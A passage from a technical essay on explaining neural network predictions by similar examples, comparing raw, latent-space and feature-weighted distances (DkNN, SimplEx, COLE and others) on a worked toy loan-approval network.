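Any two of A, B and C have the same entry in four of the eight rows. This proportion is the same for any number of objects. Each property picks out a subset of the objects, and n objects have 2ⁿ subsets. For any two objects, a quarter of the subsets contain both and a quarter contain neither, so the two always agree on exactly half of the properties.

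The tie disappears when some rows count for more than others, and the weights determine which pair is most alike. If only "x1 below 3" counts, A and B are alike and C differs. If only "x3 zero" counts, A and C are alike.

In *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, Blumson considers how to avoid the absurd conclusion that it does. One option is to say that some predicates, such as "exactly one of the two", don't correspond to real properties. Blumson argues that many versions of this idea fail. For example, the philosopher David Armstrong accepted "and" properties but not "or" or "not" properties. On Blumson's analysis, this leaves each object with at most one property, so no two different objects resemble each other. Blumson's own solution is to keep all the properties and weight them by how natural or important they are.

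Goodman had also considered importance, but thought it too unstable to rely on because it depends on who is judging. A pilot cares about a suitcase's weight, for example, while a passenger cares about its owner and destination. Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, traces both the ugly duckling theorem and Goodman's puzzle about "grue" to a language's basic predicates, since odd ones lead to odd judgments of what is alike. "Grue" is an invented predicate that applies to green things examined before a certain date and to blue things otherwise.

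Raw distance gives weight only to the columns of the dataset, in their current units. Whoever designed the form has already chosen the respects in which examples are compared, so the theorem does not apply, and raw distance is not empty in the sense that Goodman and Watanabe describe. But the designer of a loan form does not know what a network trained on its data will later depend on.

### How people settle the respects

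Psychologists studied the problem because many of their theories assume that people judge how similar things are. *Features of Similarity* (Tversky, 1977) questions whether these judgments behave like distances. A distance has to be symmetric, but people judge North Korea to be more similar to China than China is to North Korea. A distance also has to satisfy the triangle inequality, so if a is close to b and b is close to c, then a and c cannot be very far apart. Similarity can violate this because the basis of comparison can change. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because both are in the Caribbean, and Cuba was similar to Russia in its politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all.

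Tversky replaces distance with a comparison of features. If A and B are the sets of features of objects a and b, his *contrast model* defines the similarity of a to b as

S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A),

where A ∩ B contains the shared features, A − B those that only a has, and B − A those that only b has. The function f measures how prominent a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights. If α is larger than β, the features of the object one starts from count for more, and the measure becomes asymmetric. Suppose that two countries share three features, the lesser-known one has one feature of its own and the better-known one has four. With f as a simple count, θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the lesser-known country is similar to the better-known one to the degree 3 − 0.5 − 0.4 = 2.1. In the other direction the result is 3 − 2 − 0.1 = 0.9.

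In Tversky's account, f and the weights can vary with the context and the task. People also first extract a short list of relevant features from the much larger set of things they know about an object. A critic in Goodman's spirit would reply that this extraction, rather than similarity, explains the judgment.

Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for Similarity*, accept that the criticism is serious. People's similarity ratings agree fairly well, but they do not think this is enough to answer it, because the experimenter and the participants may take the same respects for granted. They also do not want to limit similarity to fixed, built-in perception, because it would then explain too little. They cite a study in which people judged a raccoon and a snake to be much more similar when the experimenter mentioned pets. Physics experts group problems by their underlying principles,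 while novices group them by surface features. When asked why a cloud is like a sponge, a five-year-old typically answers that both are round and fluffy, while an adult answers that both hold water and give it back later.

They reply to Goodman that such changes are systematic, so similarity can be flexible and still meaningful. The process of comparing two things helps determine the respects in which they are compared, and one can predict those respects by studying the process.

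This evidence is about people, and a network may not judge similarity as they do (a later section compares the two). But the reply suggests looking for a network's respects in the process that produces its predictions. Subtracting one loan form from another also compares them in definite respects, but the network does not produce its predictions that way.

### Taking the respects from the model

When someone asks why a particular model approved q, two applications are similar in the relevant sense if the model processes them similarly, whether or not a loan officer would consider them alike. Goodman's worry that importance shifts with every change of interest has much less force here, because the question fixes the interest, which is how this model reached its decision.

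Goodman offers some support for this. He suspects that people's habits of prediction may determine what they count as similar, rather than similarity guiding their predictions. A trained model is a fixed habit of prediction that one can inspect.

Charpiat and colleagues found a practical reason to measure similarity as the model does. They trained a network to align satellite photographs with maps of buildings, using maps that were themselves misaligned. After three rounds of training and realigning the maps, the median error fell from 18 pixels to 3.5. They attribute this to the network averaging out the errors. If the same input occurs n times with n different random errors in its labels, the best single prediction under squared loss is the average label, and the typical error shrinks by a factor of √n. Exact copies are rare, so the benefit depends on how many inputs the network treats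 as nearly the same, and counting neighbours by a distance chosen in advance would not give that number.

Goodman also objects that once someone states the respect in which two things are similar, the word "similar" adds nothing. "C is similar to q because income exceeds debt by two units in both" conveys no more than "income exceeds debt by two units in both". For a network this small, the objection is right, and the loan officer could leave out C and tell the applicant that their income exceeds their debt by two units. In a large network, the respects may be thousands of activations that nobody can put into words. An example can then stand in for the missing description, although the reader has to guess which of the example's properties matter.

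Most of the measures in the following sections fit one formula, which DEEL uses to organise its software:

dist(x, x′) = ‖ w(x) ⊙ φ(x) − w(x′) ⊙ φ(x′) ‖

Here φ is the projection, the feature weights w(x) contain one number for each entry of φ(x), and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The choice of φ and w determines the kind of measure:

| φ(x) | w(x) | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| the raw input | all 1 | raw distance |
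| the raw input | the same for every input | global feature weights |
| the raw input | varies by input | local feature weights |
| activations of a hidden layer | all 1 | distance in latent space |
| activations of a hidden layer | varies by input | both remedies together |

Setting w = (1, 1, 0) in the formula for every file drops x3 from the loan example. The distances become 0.71 for A, 0.80 for B and 2.83 for C. The irrelevant feature no longer makes B seem far away, but the model still denies the two nearest files, A and B. Removing the features that a model ignores is not enough if the rest still count equally and in every direction.

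When the weights vary by input, the formula compares weighted values rather than raw values. Suppose two applicants both have a debt of 2, but the weight on debt is 1 for one and 3 for the other. The weighted values are 2 and 6, so debt adds to the distance between the applicants even though their debts are equal. This makes sense if the goal is to find cases where the model relied on debt to the same extent, but less sense if the reader expects files with matching entries.

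The formula does not require the projection or weights to depend on the model. DEEL's documentation recommends that a function for computing weights use the model, but the software also accepts a fixed list of weights from any source. A projection through VGG or weights from a banking expert would fit the formula, but would again give the same neighbours for every model.

Weights can also apply to whole training examples, as in the product αᵢ K(xᵢ, x) from the theorem of Tsai and colleagues, where αᵢ multiplies the similarity score rather than the features. A file with three times the weight of another ranks above it whenever its similarity to the query is more than a third of the other's. If the weights come from the model but K still compares raw inputs, the ranking depends on how the model relied on the training files but not on how it processes the query.

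## Comparing examples in the model's internal representation

The first remedy compares activations at a chosen hidden layer instead of raw inputs. The search has four steps:

1. Run every example in the search set through the trained model.
2. Record the activations at the chosen layer, which gives one vector per example.
3. Run the query through the model and record its activations at the same layer.
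4. Return the k examples whose vectors are closest to the query's, usually by Euclidean distance or cosine similarity.

The first two steps happen only once. After that, each explanation requires one pass through the model and one search. If the bank retrains the network, the stored vectors change and the neighbours can change too, so the ranking can differ between models.

In the loan network, the latent vector of an application is (h1, h2). The query's vector is (2, 1), and the files lie at these distances from it:

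- B, with (1.2, 1): √(0.8² + 0²) = 0.80 (deny)
- A, with (1, 1.5): √(1² + 0.5²) = 1.12 (deny)
- C, with (2, 3): √(0² + 2²) = 2.00 (approve)

B was the farthest file from q on the raw inputs and is now the nearest, because x3 does not affect the hidden layer. A is now farther from q, because its lower income and higher debt both reduce h1. But the nearest file is still a denied one. The only approved file is now the farthest, even though its h1 equals q's and h1 accounts for nearly all of q's score.

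Cosine similarity doesn't help. It is 0.97 for B and 0.87 for both A and C, even though the model denies A and approves C. A and C tie because C's vector is exactly twice A's, and cosine similarity doesn't depend on length.

### The trained model as a distance

*Case-based explanation of non-case-based learning methods* (Caruana, Kangarloo and colleagues, 1999) proposed using the trained model as the distance metric and recommended the approach for medicine. For a neural network, Poché and colleagues write this measure as the Euclidean distance between two examples' activations in the last hidden layer.

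Caruana and colleagues meant the idea to work for decision trees as well. In a tree, the leaf an input reaches takes the place of its activations, and two inputs that reach the same leaf got the same results on the same tests. For a random forest, which combines many trees, the usual similarity is the fraction of trees in which two inputs share a leaf. If q and C share a leaf in two trees out of three, their similarity is 2/3. This is also a latent-space measure. Each input can be represented by a vector with one entry per leaf, 1 for the leaves it reaches and 0 elsewhere, and the inner product of two such vectors is the number of leaves the inputs share.

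Few researchers took up the idea at first. *How Case Based Reasoning Explained Neural Networks* (2019) reports a close reading of 90 articles that combined the two techniques and mentioned explanation. Only 34, describing 21 systems, used cases to explain a network. In the rest, the network typically computed features or weights for a k-NN system that made the predictions. Raaijmakers, Sappelli and Kraaij (2017) revived the idea for deep text classifiers, searching for a query's neighbours in latent space. They used a separate measure of document similarity to check how alike the query and those neighbours were as texts.

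### What each layer keeps and discards

A deep network has many hidden layers, so we have to choose which one to use when comparing examples. A layer can discard information about the input, and later layers can't recover it from that layer's output. In the loan network, the applicants (1, 2, 0) and (0, 2, 0) both have the latent vector (0, 2), because ReLU turns any negative x1 − x2 into 0. This removes the difference in their incomes, so the network must give them the same score.

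The output layer discards much more information, which is why the applicant with a debt of 41 has the same score as q. In the hidden layer, the two are about 40 units apart. Latent distance can therefore separate two inputs that reach the same output for different reasons, provided it is measured in a layer before their representations merge.

For an image classifier, Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025), in *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, show what this choice does to the retrieved examples. They trained ResNet18, a standard image network with 20 convolutional layers in their numbering, and searched the training set by cosine similarity at different layers. One query was a photograph of a blue car on a white background:

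- The first layers returned images with similar colours and textures, whatever object they showed.
- Middle layers, such as 7, 9 and 14, returned cars with a similar front, headlights in similar places and visible tyres.
- The last layers returned members of the same category, some of which looked quite unlike the query.

These descriptions are Dong and colleagues' own interpretation of the retrieved images. For example, they infer that tyres are critical to the classification because every neighbour at layer 14 has visible tyres. But nearly all photographs of cars show tyres, so the neighbours would have them even if the network ignored them.

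Pooling discards a different kind of information. A convolutional layer produces a grid of vectors, one for each region of the image, and a pooling layer summarises the grid, often by averaging the vectors. One example in DEEL's documentation uses the final convolutional block of ResNet50, a larger relative of ResNet18. For a standard image, that block outputs a 7 × 7 grid with 2,048 numbers per region, or 100,352 in all, which average pooling reduces to 2,048.

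Suppose one of those numbers measures how much a region looks like a wheel, and the grid has only four regions. An image with a wheel in the first region has the values (1, 0, 0, 0), and one with a wheel in the last has (0, 0, 0, 1). Before pooling, they are √2 ≈ 1.41 apart. Pooling averages each image's values to 0.25, so the distance becomes 0. Two photographs that differ only in where the car stands would therefore match closely. But pooling would also treat one clear wheel the same as four faint hints of one, since (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) has the same average.

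If the network's later layers use only the average, the position of the wheel cannot affect the prediction, and an explanation can ignore it. If they use the whole grid, a search on averages would miss differences that the prediction depends on. DEEL's software offers both the last convolutional layer and the last layer before softmax, the function that turns class scores into probabilities.

### Using every layer

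Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, avoid the choice by searching at every layer. Their method, DkNN, finds the k training examples with the highest cosine similarity to the query at each layer and collects their labels. For each candidate label j, it then counts the neighbours that disagree:

α(q, j) = number of neighbours, over all layers, whose label is not j.

Papernot and McDaniel call this count the nonconformity of the label. To find out how large a normal count is, they compute it for a calibration set, which consists of labeled examples that took no part in training. The support for label j is

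p(q, j) = fraction of calibration examples whose nonconformity is at least α(q, j).

DkNN predicts the label with the highest p, and this p is the prediction's *credibility*. Suppose a network has three layers and k is 75, which gives 225 neighbours, and 20 of them have labels that differ from the best-supported one. If 60 of 750 calibration examples have 20 or more neighbours whose labels differ from their own, the credibility is 60/750 = 0.08, which means the training data give this prediction unusually little support. The calibration also accounts for early layers, where neighbours often share the query's colours but not its label, because the calibration examples have the same problem.

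Papernot and McDaniel tested DkNN with k = 75 on handwritten digits (MNIST), photographed house numbers and traffic signs. It was about as accurate as the networks alone, with 99.1% against 99.2% on digits, 90.9% against 90.6% on house numbers, and 93.6% against 93.4% on traffic signs. When they gave the digit network images of letters, which are unlike its training data, DkNN's average credibility was 6%, while the network's average probability for its prediction was 33%.

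Searching for neighbours at every layer can also show where a prediction goes wrong. Papernot and McDaniel reason that an input starts out in the correct class, so if the network misclassifies it, some layer must have moved its representation towards the wrong one. They examined adversarial examples, inputs altered very slightly to cause an error, and found that many neighbours in the early layers still had the original label. CleverHans' interactive explainer *How to know when machine learning does not know* (2019) similarly shows that as the alteration grows, the neighbours switch to the wrong class at the output layer first and at the earliest layer last.

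This evidence is about detecting errors. As an explanation, DkNN was tested on a single case, a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football, which a well-known image network classifies as a basketball. Earlier researchers had taken the error as a sign of racial bias in the model. Papernot and McDaniel retrieved the ten nearest training images in the predicted class, using only the last hidden layer. All ten showed basketball players, seven black and three white, and the basketballs resembled the football in colour and position. When they cropped the ball out, the prediction changed to "racket" and the neighbours became white tennis players on green lawns.

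They conclude that the ball contributed to the first prediction, along with skin colour. The neighbours suggested this but could not establish it, because they shared all of skin colour, ball, clothing and pose with the query. The evidence for the ball came from changing the input and checking how the prediction changed.

### When the neighbours make the prediction

Dong and colleagues apply a k-NN classifier, which they call EBE-DNN, to the activations of a single layer. Each of the k neighbours has a weight of 1/k, and these weights are the explanation.

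They compared EBE-DNN with the underlying ResNet18 on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small grayscale pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles). They plot the accuracies without stating them as numbers. On CIFAR-10, EBE-DNN roughly matched the network with activations from layers 16 and 19 but did much worse with layer 15, whose neighbours often belonged to other classes. On MNIST it beat the network with almost any layer, and on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST the middle layers did best. The number of examples mattered much less than the layer, and Dong and colleagues recommend ten. (They describe CIFAR-10 as grayscale, which must be a slip, given their discussion of the blue cars.)

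Dong and colleagues treat this accuracy as a sign that EBE-DNN's explanations agree with the network's decisions. But two classifiers that are each right on 95% of queries can still disagree on as many as 10%, because they can make different mistakes. Where EBE-DNN is more accurate than the network, the two must disagree on some queries, and the ten examples for those queries support a prediction the network did not make. Judging whether the neighbours explain the network would require counting how often the two predictions match, query by query. DkNN has the same gap, since its table also compares accuracies.

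### Rebuilding the query from a corpus

A nearest-neighbour search doesn't show how well the neighbours jointly represent the query. *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples* (Crabbé, Qian and colleagues, 2021) introduces a method that does, called SimplEx. It describes the query as a mixture of examples, such as "66% like this patient and 34% like that one". The user chooses the set of examples, called the *corpus*, which need not come from the training set, so a doctor could use patients she knows.

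SimplEx requires the last hidden layer to feed the output linearly, so that the model first computes a latent vector h = g(x) and then an output l(h). For a classifier, the output here means the class scores before softmax. The method looks for weights w₁, w₂, …, none negative and all adding up to 1, that make the mixture

ĥ = Σ w_c h_c

as close as possible to the query's latent vector h, where h_c is the latent vector of corpus example c. Because l is linear, the same weights apply to the outputs: l(ĥ) = Σ w_c l(h_c). A mixture of raw inputs would not have this property, since the model as a whole is not linear.

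The remaining distance, r = ‖h − ĥ‖, is the *residual*. It is 0 if some mixture of corpus examples matches the query exactly, and it limits the error in the output. In a network with one output, the error is at most r times the length of the output weight vector.

With the three loan files as the corpus, the best mixture for q is 86% B and 14% C. The mixture's latent vector is (1.31, 1.28) and the query's is (2, 1), so the residual is 0.74. The mixture scores 2.75, which would mean "deny", while the query scores 4.1. A residual of 0.74 allows an error of up to 1.49 in the score, which is more than the query's margin of 1.1 above the threshold. The loan officer therefore has a warning, which a nearest-neighbour search would not give, that these files do not account for the approval.

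The weights answer only half of the question, because the reader still doesn't know what connects the corpus examples to the query. SimplEx adds a second step for this. It starts from a baseline input x⁰, such as a black image or an average patient, and moves in a straight line to a corpus example x. Along the way, it adds up how much each input feature shifts the latent vector. For feature i, the total is the *integrated Jacobian*,

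jᵢ = (xᵢ − x⁰ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂g/∂xᵢ (x⁰ + t(x − x⁰)) dt,

which is a vector in latent space. SimplEx then measures how far this vector points from the baseline towards the query:

pᵢ = ⟨jᵢ, h − h⁰⟩ / ‖h − h⁰‖²,

where h⁰ is the latent vector of the baseline and ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product. A positive pᵢ means that the feature moves the example towards the query, and a negative one means that it moves it away.

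For the loan files, take an application with zeros everywhere as the baseline. Along the lines to B and C, neither ReLU changes its input, so the derivatives are constant: (1, 0) for x1, (−1, 1) for x2 and (0, 0) for x3. File B has x1 = 2.2, so j₁ = (2.2, 0) and p₁ = (2.2 × 2) / 5 = 0.88. The other values follow in the same way:

| | Weight in the mixture | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.86 | 0.88 | −0.20 | 0 |
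| C | 0.14 | 2.00 | −0.60 | 0 |

The loan officer can see from the table that income links B to the query. The two forms differ most on x3, but that difference has no effect. The values multiplied by their weights add up to 0.78 instead of 1, again because the mixture is not exact.

Crabbé and colleagues tested the mixtures on a mortality model for prostate cancer, with a corpus of 100 patients, and on an MNIST classifier, with a corpus of 1,000 images. About five examples per query were enough to reconstruct both the latent vectors and the outputs accurately. Averages of the nearest neighbours were less accurate, and adding more neighbours made them worse. This is expected, because SimplEx chooses its weights to minimise the latent error, which is one of the two scores. The comparison does show that a fixed k is a poor choice when the number of relevant examples varies.

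The residual can help identify examples that differ from those in the corpus. Using a corpus of American patients, Crabbé and colleagues ranked 100 American and 100 British patients by residual. The British patients, who were generally older and at earlier stages of the disease, tended to come first, and this ranking found them faster than a nearest-neighbour ranking did. When the researchers repeated the test with handwritten letters hidden among digits, the methods did about equally well.

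To test the second step, they blackened the most important pixels in each of 500 corpus images and measured how much the residual grew. Pixels chosen by SimplEx increased it more than pixels chosen by Integrated Gradients, an attribution method, when they blackened only a few. But the test measured the effect on the latent vector, whereas Integrated Gradients explains the output.

The weights in a mixture are not always unique. If one corpus vector lies halfway between two others, several sets of weights describe a query near it equally well. Crabbé and colleagues prove that the weights are unique if no corpus vector is redundant in this sense, which limits the corpus to one more example than the latent space has dimensions. Both of their models have 50 latent dimensions, so the limit is 51 examples, and both corpora exceed it.

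The choice of corpus can also change what an explanation suggests about a prediction. For one British patient whom the model misclassified, the American corpus gave a mixture of very similar patients whom the model had classified correctly. When the corpus was British, the most important patient in the mixture was one whom the model had misclassified. Only the second mixture would have warned a doctor that the prediction might be wrong. Crabbé and colleagues also asked ten clinicians about the method. Nine agreed that it matters to know which features make two patients similar or different, but only four thought it important to choose the corpus themselves.

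### Language models and sparse features

A language model complicates the second step of the search because it produces a separate activation vector for every token (a word or piece of a word). To compare whole texts, one has to pick one token's vector or pool the vectors. Pooling loses the order of the tokens, much as it loses the position of a wheel in an image.

The individual activations are also hard to interpret. Many researchers therefore use a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rewrites an activation vector h as a much longer vector z in which most entries are 0. A second part of the autoencoder turns z back into an approximation ĥ. Training minimises

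‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|,

where the first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, the second rewards zeros, and λ sets the balance. Each entry of z is a feature, and ideally it corresponds to a recognisable concept. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that one can interpret a feature by finding the inputs that activate it most. This already is a kind of explanation by example, though it explains a feature and not a prediction.

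Sparse features could help address Goodman's complaint about unstated respects. If two texts share ten active features and each feature has a name, the explanation can list the respects in which the texts are alike. *Latent Terms* (2026) extracts sparse features from models for document search and treats them as a vocabulary for BM25, a standard keyword-search formula. *Follow the Features* (2026) uses them to help choose data for fine-tuning a language model. Neither paper tests whether texts with shared features explain a particular prediction. A feature can also be active without affecting the prediction, so a match on sparse features would need the same scrutiny as a match on ordinary activations.

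### The same function at a different scale

Latent distance has a more basic problem, which a small change to the loan network brings out. Divide h2 by 10 and multiply its output weight by 10:

h2′ = ReLU(0.1 x2)

f = 2 h1 + 1 h2′

Since ReLU(0.1 x2) = 0.1 ReLU(x2), every application gets the same score as before. Nobody could distinguish the two networks by their predictions, on these files or any others. But the latent vectors are now (2, 0.1) for q, (1, 0.15) for A, (1.2, 0.1) for B and (2, 0.3) for C, and the distances have changed:

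| | Original network | Rescaled network | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.12 | 1.00 | deny |
| B | 0.80 | 0.80 | deny |
| C | 2.00 | 0.20 | approve |

The nearest file has changed from B to C. If we replace 0.1 with a general factor c, C is nearest whenever c is below 0.4. Raw distance did not depend on the model, but latent distance can give different neighbours even when two models compute the same function.

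SimplEx has the same weakness whenever the residual is not 0. Rescaling the network changes the best mixture for q from 86% B and 14% C to 6% B and 94% C. An exact mixture would remain exact, because the equation h = Σ w_c h_c holds separately in each dimension and stays true when one dimension shrinks.

The activation h2 affects the score only through its product with the output weight, and this product is the same in both networks, since 0.1 × h2 in one equals 1 × h2′ in the other. The networks do have different parameters, and an explanation of how a model reached its prediction may depend on its parameters, but this difference does not change what h2 contributes to the score. Latent distance counts the activation and ignores the weight. This is also why C looked distant, because its h2 differs from the query's by 2, but this changes the score by only 0.2. Multiplying each activation by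 its output weight cancels the factor c and gives the contributions discussed in the next section.

A stronger reply is that training makes some scales more likely than others. Many networks are trained with *weight decay*, which penalises the sum of the squared weights. Among all the rescaled versions of the loan network, the one with the smallest sum multiplies h1 by 1.19 and h2 by 0.32. Its distances are 0.63 for C, 0.95 for B and 1.20 for A, so the approved file, C, is nearest. This happens because weight decay shrinks the activations of units whose output weights are small relative to their input weights. That gives some reason to trust latent distance in networks trained this way, but it also means that the neighbours can depend on a training setting that nobody chose with explanations in mind.

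A random forest's internal representation can also change without changing its predictions, even though it has no activations to rescale. If someone splits a leaf in two and gives both halves the old prediction, the forest computes the same function, but inputs that shared the leaf may now fall in different leaves.

### Whether cosine similarity avoids the problem

Dong and colleagues chose cosine similarity partly because it is robust to changes of magnitude. It stays the same when the whole vector is scaled, but it can change when a single dimension is scaled. For example, if the query is (1, 1) and the two examples are (2, 1) and (1, 3), the cosines are 0.95 and 0.89, so the first example is more similar to the query. If the second dimension is multiplied by 10 in all three vectors, the cosines become 0.995 and 0.998, so the second example is more similar.

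*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) works out the consequences for a simple recommender system. The system learns a vector for each user and each item, such as a film, and predicts a user's interest in an item from the inner product of their vectors. Multiplying one dimension of all the user vectors by some number and dividing the same dimension of all the item vectors by it leaves every prediction unchanged, but generally changes the cosine between two items or two users.

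Whether training determines the scale depends on the penalty term. If the penalty applies only to the product of the two sets of vectors, any scale is equally good. Steck and colleagues show that when the vectors have as many dimensions as there are items, one permitted scaling makes the cosine between any two different items exactly 0, so each item is similar only to itself. Another makes the cosines between users equal to those of the raw data, so they don't reflect what the model learned. If the penalty applies to each set of vectors separately, as weight decay does, the cosines are unique, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether they are also the best ones.

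They illustrate this with simulated data on 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known clusters. Three permitted scalings, none of them extreme, gave very different results for which items are alike. Their proofs cover only linear models. They expect similar or worse problems in deep networks, because different layers may have different penalties, but they do not demonstrate this. Networks with ReLU units allow the rescaling, as the loan network shows.

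*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) attributes the problem to the training procedure, not to cosine similarity. If the system scales every vector to length 1 during training, the freedom disappears. Scaling the vectors only after training does not remove it, according to the paper's theorem. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) argues more broadly that researchers should prefer quantities that stay the same under every change of coordinates that preserves the information in a representation. Euclidean distance and cosine similarity do not stay the same under all such changes.

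Other critics of cosine similarity compare it with human judgment instead. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) found that with vectors from the language model BERT, cosine similarity gives frequent words lower similarity scores than people do. If the goal is to explain BERT rather than to match human judgment, this would be a fault only if BERT processed those words more alike than the scores indicate.

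Steck and colleagues suggest two remedies. One is to train with cosine similarity or normalise the data from the start, but this doesn't help a loan officer whose network is already in use. The other is to compare the model's reconstructions of the original data instead of its latent representations. A recommender outputs these reconstructions, but a classifier outputs only class scores, and comparing those would again select the applicant with a debt of 41.

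## Weighting features by their relevance to the prediction

Latent distance ranked C last because it counted C's large difference in h2 but ignored the small output weight on h2. The second remedy weights the difference in each feature by how much the prediction depends on that feature. Most early methods weight the raw inputs. A loan officer can interpret these weights directly because they apply to income and debt rather than hidden units.

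### One set of weights for every query

Global feature weights are the same for all inputs. Starting in 1999, Chung-Kwan Shin and colleagues at KAIST in South Korea computed such weights from trained neural networks and used them in a k-NN search. According to Keane and Kenny, Shin's group was apparently the first to explicitly pair a network with k-NN for explanation, using the network to make accurate predictions and the search to supply examples.

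The group compared four schemes, called sensitivity, activity, saliency and relevance. Activity depends on how much the activations vary over the training data, while saliency and relevance use the network's connection weights. Sensitivity measures how much the prediction changes when a feature is missing:

1. Record the network's prediction for a training example.
2. Set feature i to 0, leave the other features as they are, and record the new prediction.
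3. Take the absolute difference between the two predictions.
4. Repeat this for all n training examples and average the differences.

As a formula,

Sᵢ = (1/n) Σₓ |f(x) − f(x with xᵢ = 0)|.

For the loan network, the changes in the score are:

| | x1 set to 0 | x2 set to 0 | x3 set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.00 | 2.85 | 0 |
| B | 2.40 | 1.90 | 0 |
| C | 4.00 | 5.70 | 0 |
| Average | 2.80 | 3.48 | 0 |

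The bottom row lists the weights. Multiplying each difference from q by its weight before computing the Euclidean distance gives 2.23 for A, 2.24 for B and 8.94 for C. As with the earlier weights (1, 1, 0), dropping x3 makes B about as close to q as A is, but C, the approved file, is still by far the most distant.

No other choice of weights would fix this. C differs from q by 2 on both income and debt, and A differs by 0.5 on both, so C is four times as far away as A unless both weights are 0. The network responds mainly to x1 − x2, so a higher income can make up for a higher debt. A distance with one weight per input adds the two differences, so they cannot cancel.

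Sensitivity also has problems. It gives debt more weight than income, although around these files a unit of income changes the score slightly more than a unit of debt. This happens because setting income to 0 lowers h1 only until ReLU stops it at 0, while ReLU doesn't limit the rise in h1 when debt is set to 0. The weights don't correct for units either. If the bank recorded income in a unit a thousand times smaller, and the network's parameters changed to match, setting income to 0 would have the same effect as before, so its weight would stay the same. But every difference in income would be a thousand times larger, so the features still need rescaling before the search.

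In the KAIST tests, sensitivity and activity seemed to work best, but Keane and Kenny note that the conclusions varied between datasets.

Global weights can also come from models other than neural networks. *When a CBR in Hand is Better than Twins in the Bush* (Ahmed, Barua and colleagues, 2022) predicts flight delays with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees and reports each feature's importance. The paper uses these importances as weights in a search that averages the delays of the three nearest flights. The search was meant to explain XGBoost, but it was more accurate. On the roughly 67,000 test cases that the models predicted best, its average error was 0.52 minutes, compared with 2.72 for XGBoost.

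Ahmed and colleagues conclude that there is no need here to pair XGBoost with a search that explains it, because the search alone is more accurate and easier to interpret, although it still takes its weights from XGBoost. However, the two were tested somewhat differently. XGBoost was trained on flights between May and August and tested on days in September and October, while the search used leave-one-out predictions, which may have let it consult other flights from the same days. Even if the search is more accurate, it explains XGBoost poorly, because those average errors imply that the two sets of predictions differ by at least 2.2 minutes on average. The search may be a good replacement for XGBoost, but the neighbours it finds explain its own predictions rather than XGBoost's.

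### Weights for a particular query

A global weight gives a feature the same importance for every input. In the loan network, income matters a great deal for q but not at all for an applicant with an income of 1 and a debt of 2, because h1 is 0 for that applicant and stays 0 if income changes a little.

Local weights can vary from one input to the next. Park and colleagues, from the same KAIST group, found in 2004 that local weights did markedly better than global ones. But they trained a network to produce weights for each query rather than predictions. As Keane and Kenny point out, the method therefore can't be used to explain a network already trained to predict.

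In 2005, Conor Nugent and Pádraig Cunningham in Ireland published a method that works with an existing model:

1. Create many artificial variations of the query by perturbing its features.
2. Ask the model for its prediction on each variation.
3. Fit a linear model to these predictions.
4. Use the coefficients of the linear model as feature weights in a k-NN search over the real training data.

One method perturbs the query, fits a linear model, and uses the coefficients to weight features when searching for similar examples. It was applied to a network trained on blood-alcohol data. LIME, a popular attribution method from 2016, also perturbs the query and fits a linear model, but it shows the coefficients to the user instead of searching with them.

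The method needs only the model's predictions, so it works for any type of model. But it requires a new artificial dataset for every query, and Poché and colleagues warn that this may not suit inputs with many features or a large number of queries.

Close to q, the loan network's score is exactly 2 x1 − 1.9 x2, so the linear model recovers the coefficients 2, −1.9 and 0. The distances are then 1.38 for A, 1.60 for B and 5.52 for C. These weights do adjust to a change of units, because a coefficient measures the effect of one unit. But someone has to choose the size of the perturbations. Large perturbations would produce applicants with more debt than income, for whom income has no effect, so the fit would give income too little weight.

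The local weights still leave C exactly four times as far away as A. Keeping the minus sign and adding up the weighted differences before taking the absolute value would amount to comparing scores, which failed earlier when it matched q with an applicant who had no income and a debt of 41. It would put C first, because the scores of C and q differ by only 2 × 2 − 1.9 × 2 = 0.2. The formula for weighted distance in the survey by Poché and colleagues, read literally, also adds up the signed differences first, though that is probably a slip of notation.

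### Twin systems and contributions

Kenny and Keane (2019) compared these older methods with a new one in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*. They use the term *twin system* for a neural network paired with a case-based system that explains the network's predictions. Both use the same dataset, and the case-based system takes its feature weights from the network.

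*Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) later relaxed the condition about weights. The case-based system may now use other information about the network, such as its predictions near the decision boundary, so the definition also covers methods for counterfactuals and semi-factuals.

The new method is called COLE, short for *contributions oriented local explanations*. It starts from a linear model,

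f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + b,

in which feature i contributes cᵢ = wᵢxᵢ to the output. Kenny and Keane argue that one should look for similar examples among the contributions, because they represent the model's decision more closely than either the feature values or the weights do on their own.

A non-linear network has no single set of weights wᵢ that holds everywhere, so COLE estimates the contributions with an attribution method. It computes them once for every training example and again for each query. The distance is then

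dist(q, x) = ‖c(q) − c(x)‖,

where c(x) is the vector of contributions for x. Nugent and Cunningham applied the query's weights to every training example. In COLE, each training example has its own.

Kenny and Keane tried three attribution methods:

- *Integrated Gradients* averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference input to the actual one, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two inputs.
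- *DeepLIFT* compares each activation with its value for a reference input and traces the differences back from the output.
- *Layer-wise relevance propagation*, or LRP, divides the output score among the units of the layer below and repeats this layer by layer.

On the loan files, COLE with raw inputs does no better than local weights. With an all-zero application as the reference, Integrated Gradients gives q the contributions (6, −1.9, 0). The distances to A, B and C are again 1.38, 1.60 and 5.52, because the same linear formula holds for all four applications.

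The result changes when the search uses contributions from the hidden layer. The score is 2 h1 + 0.1 h2, so the two contributions are 2 h1 and 0.1 h2:

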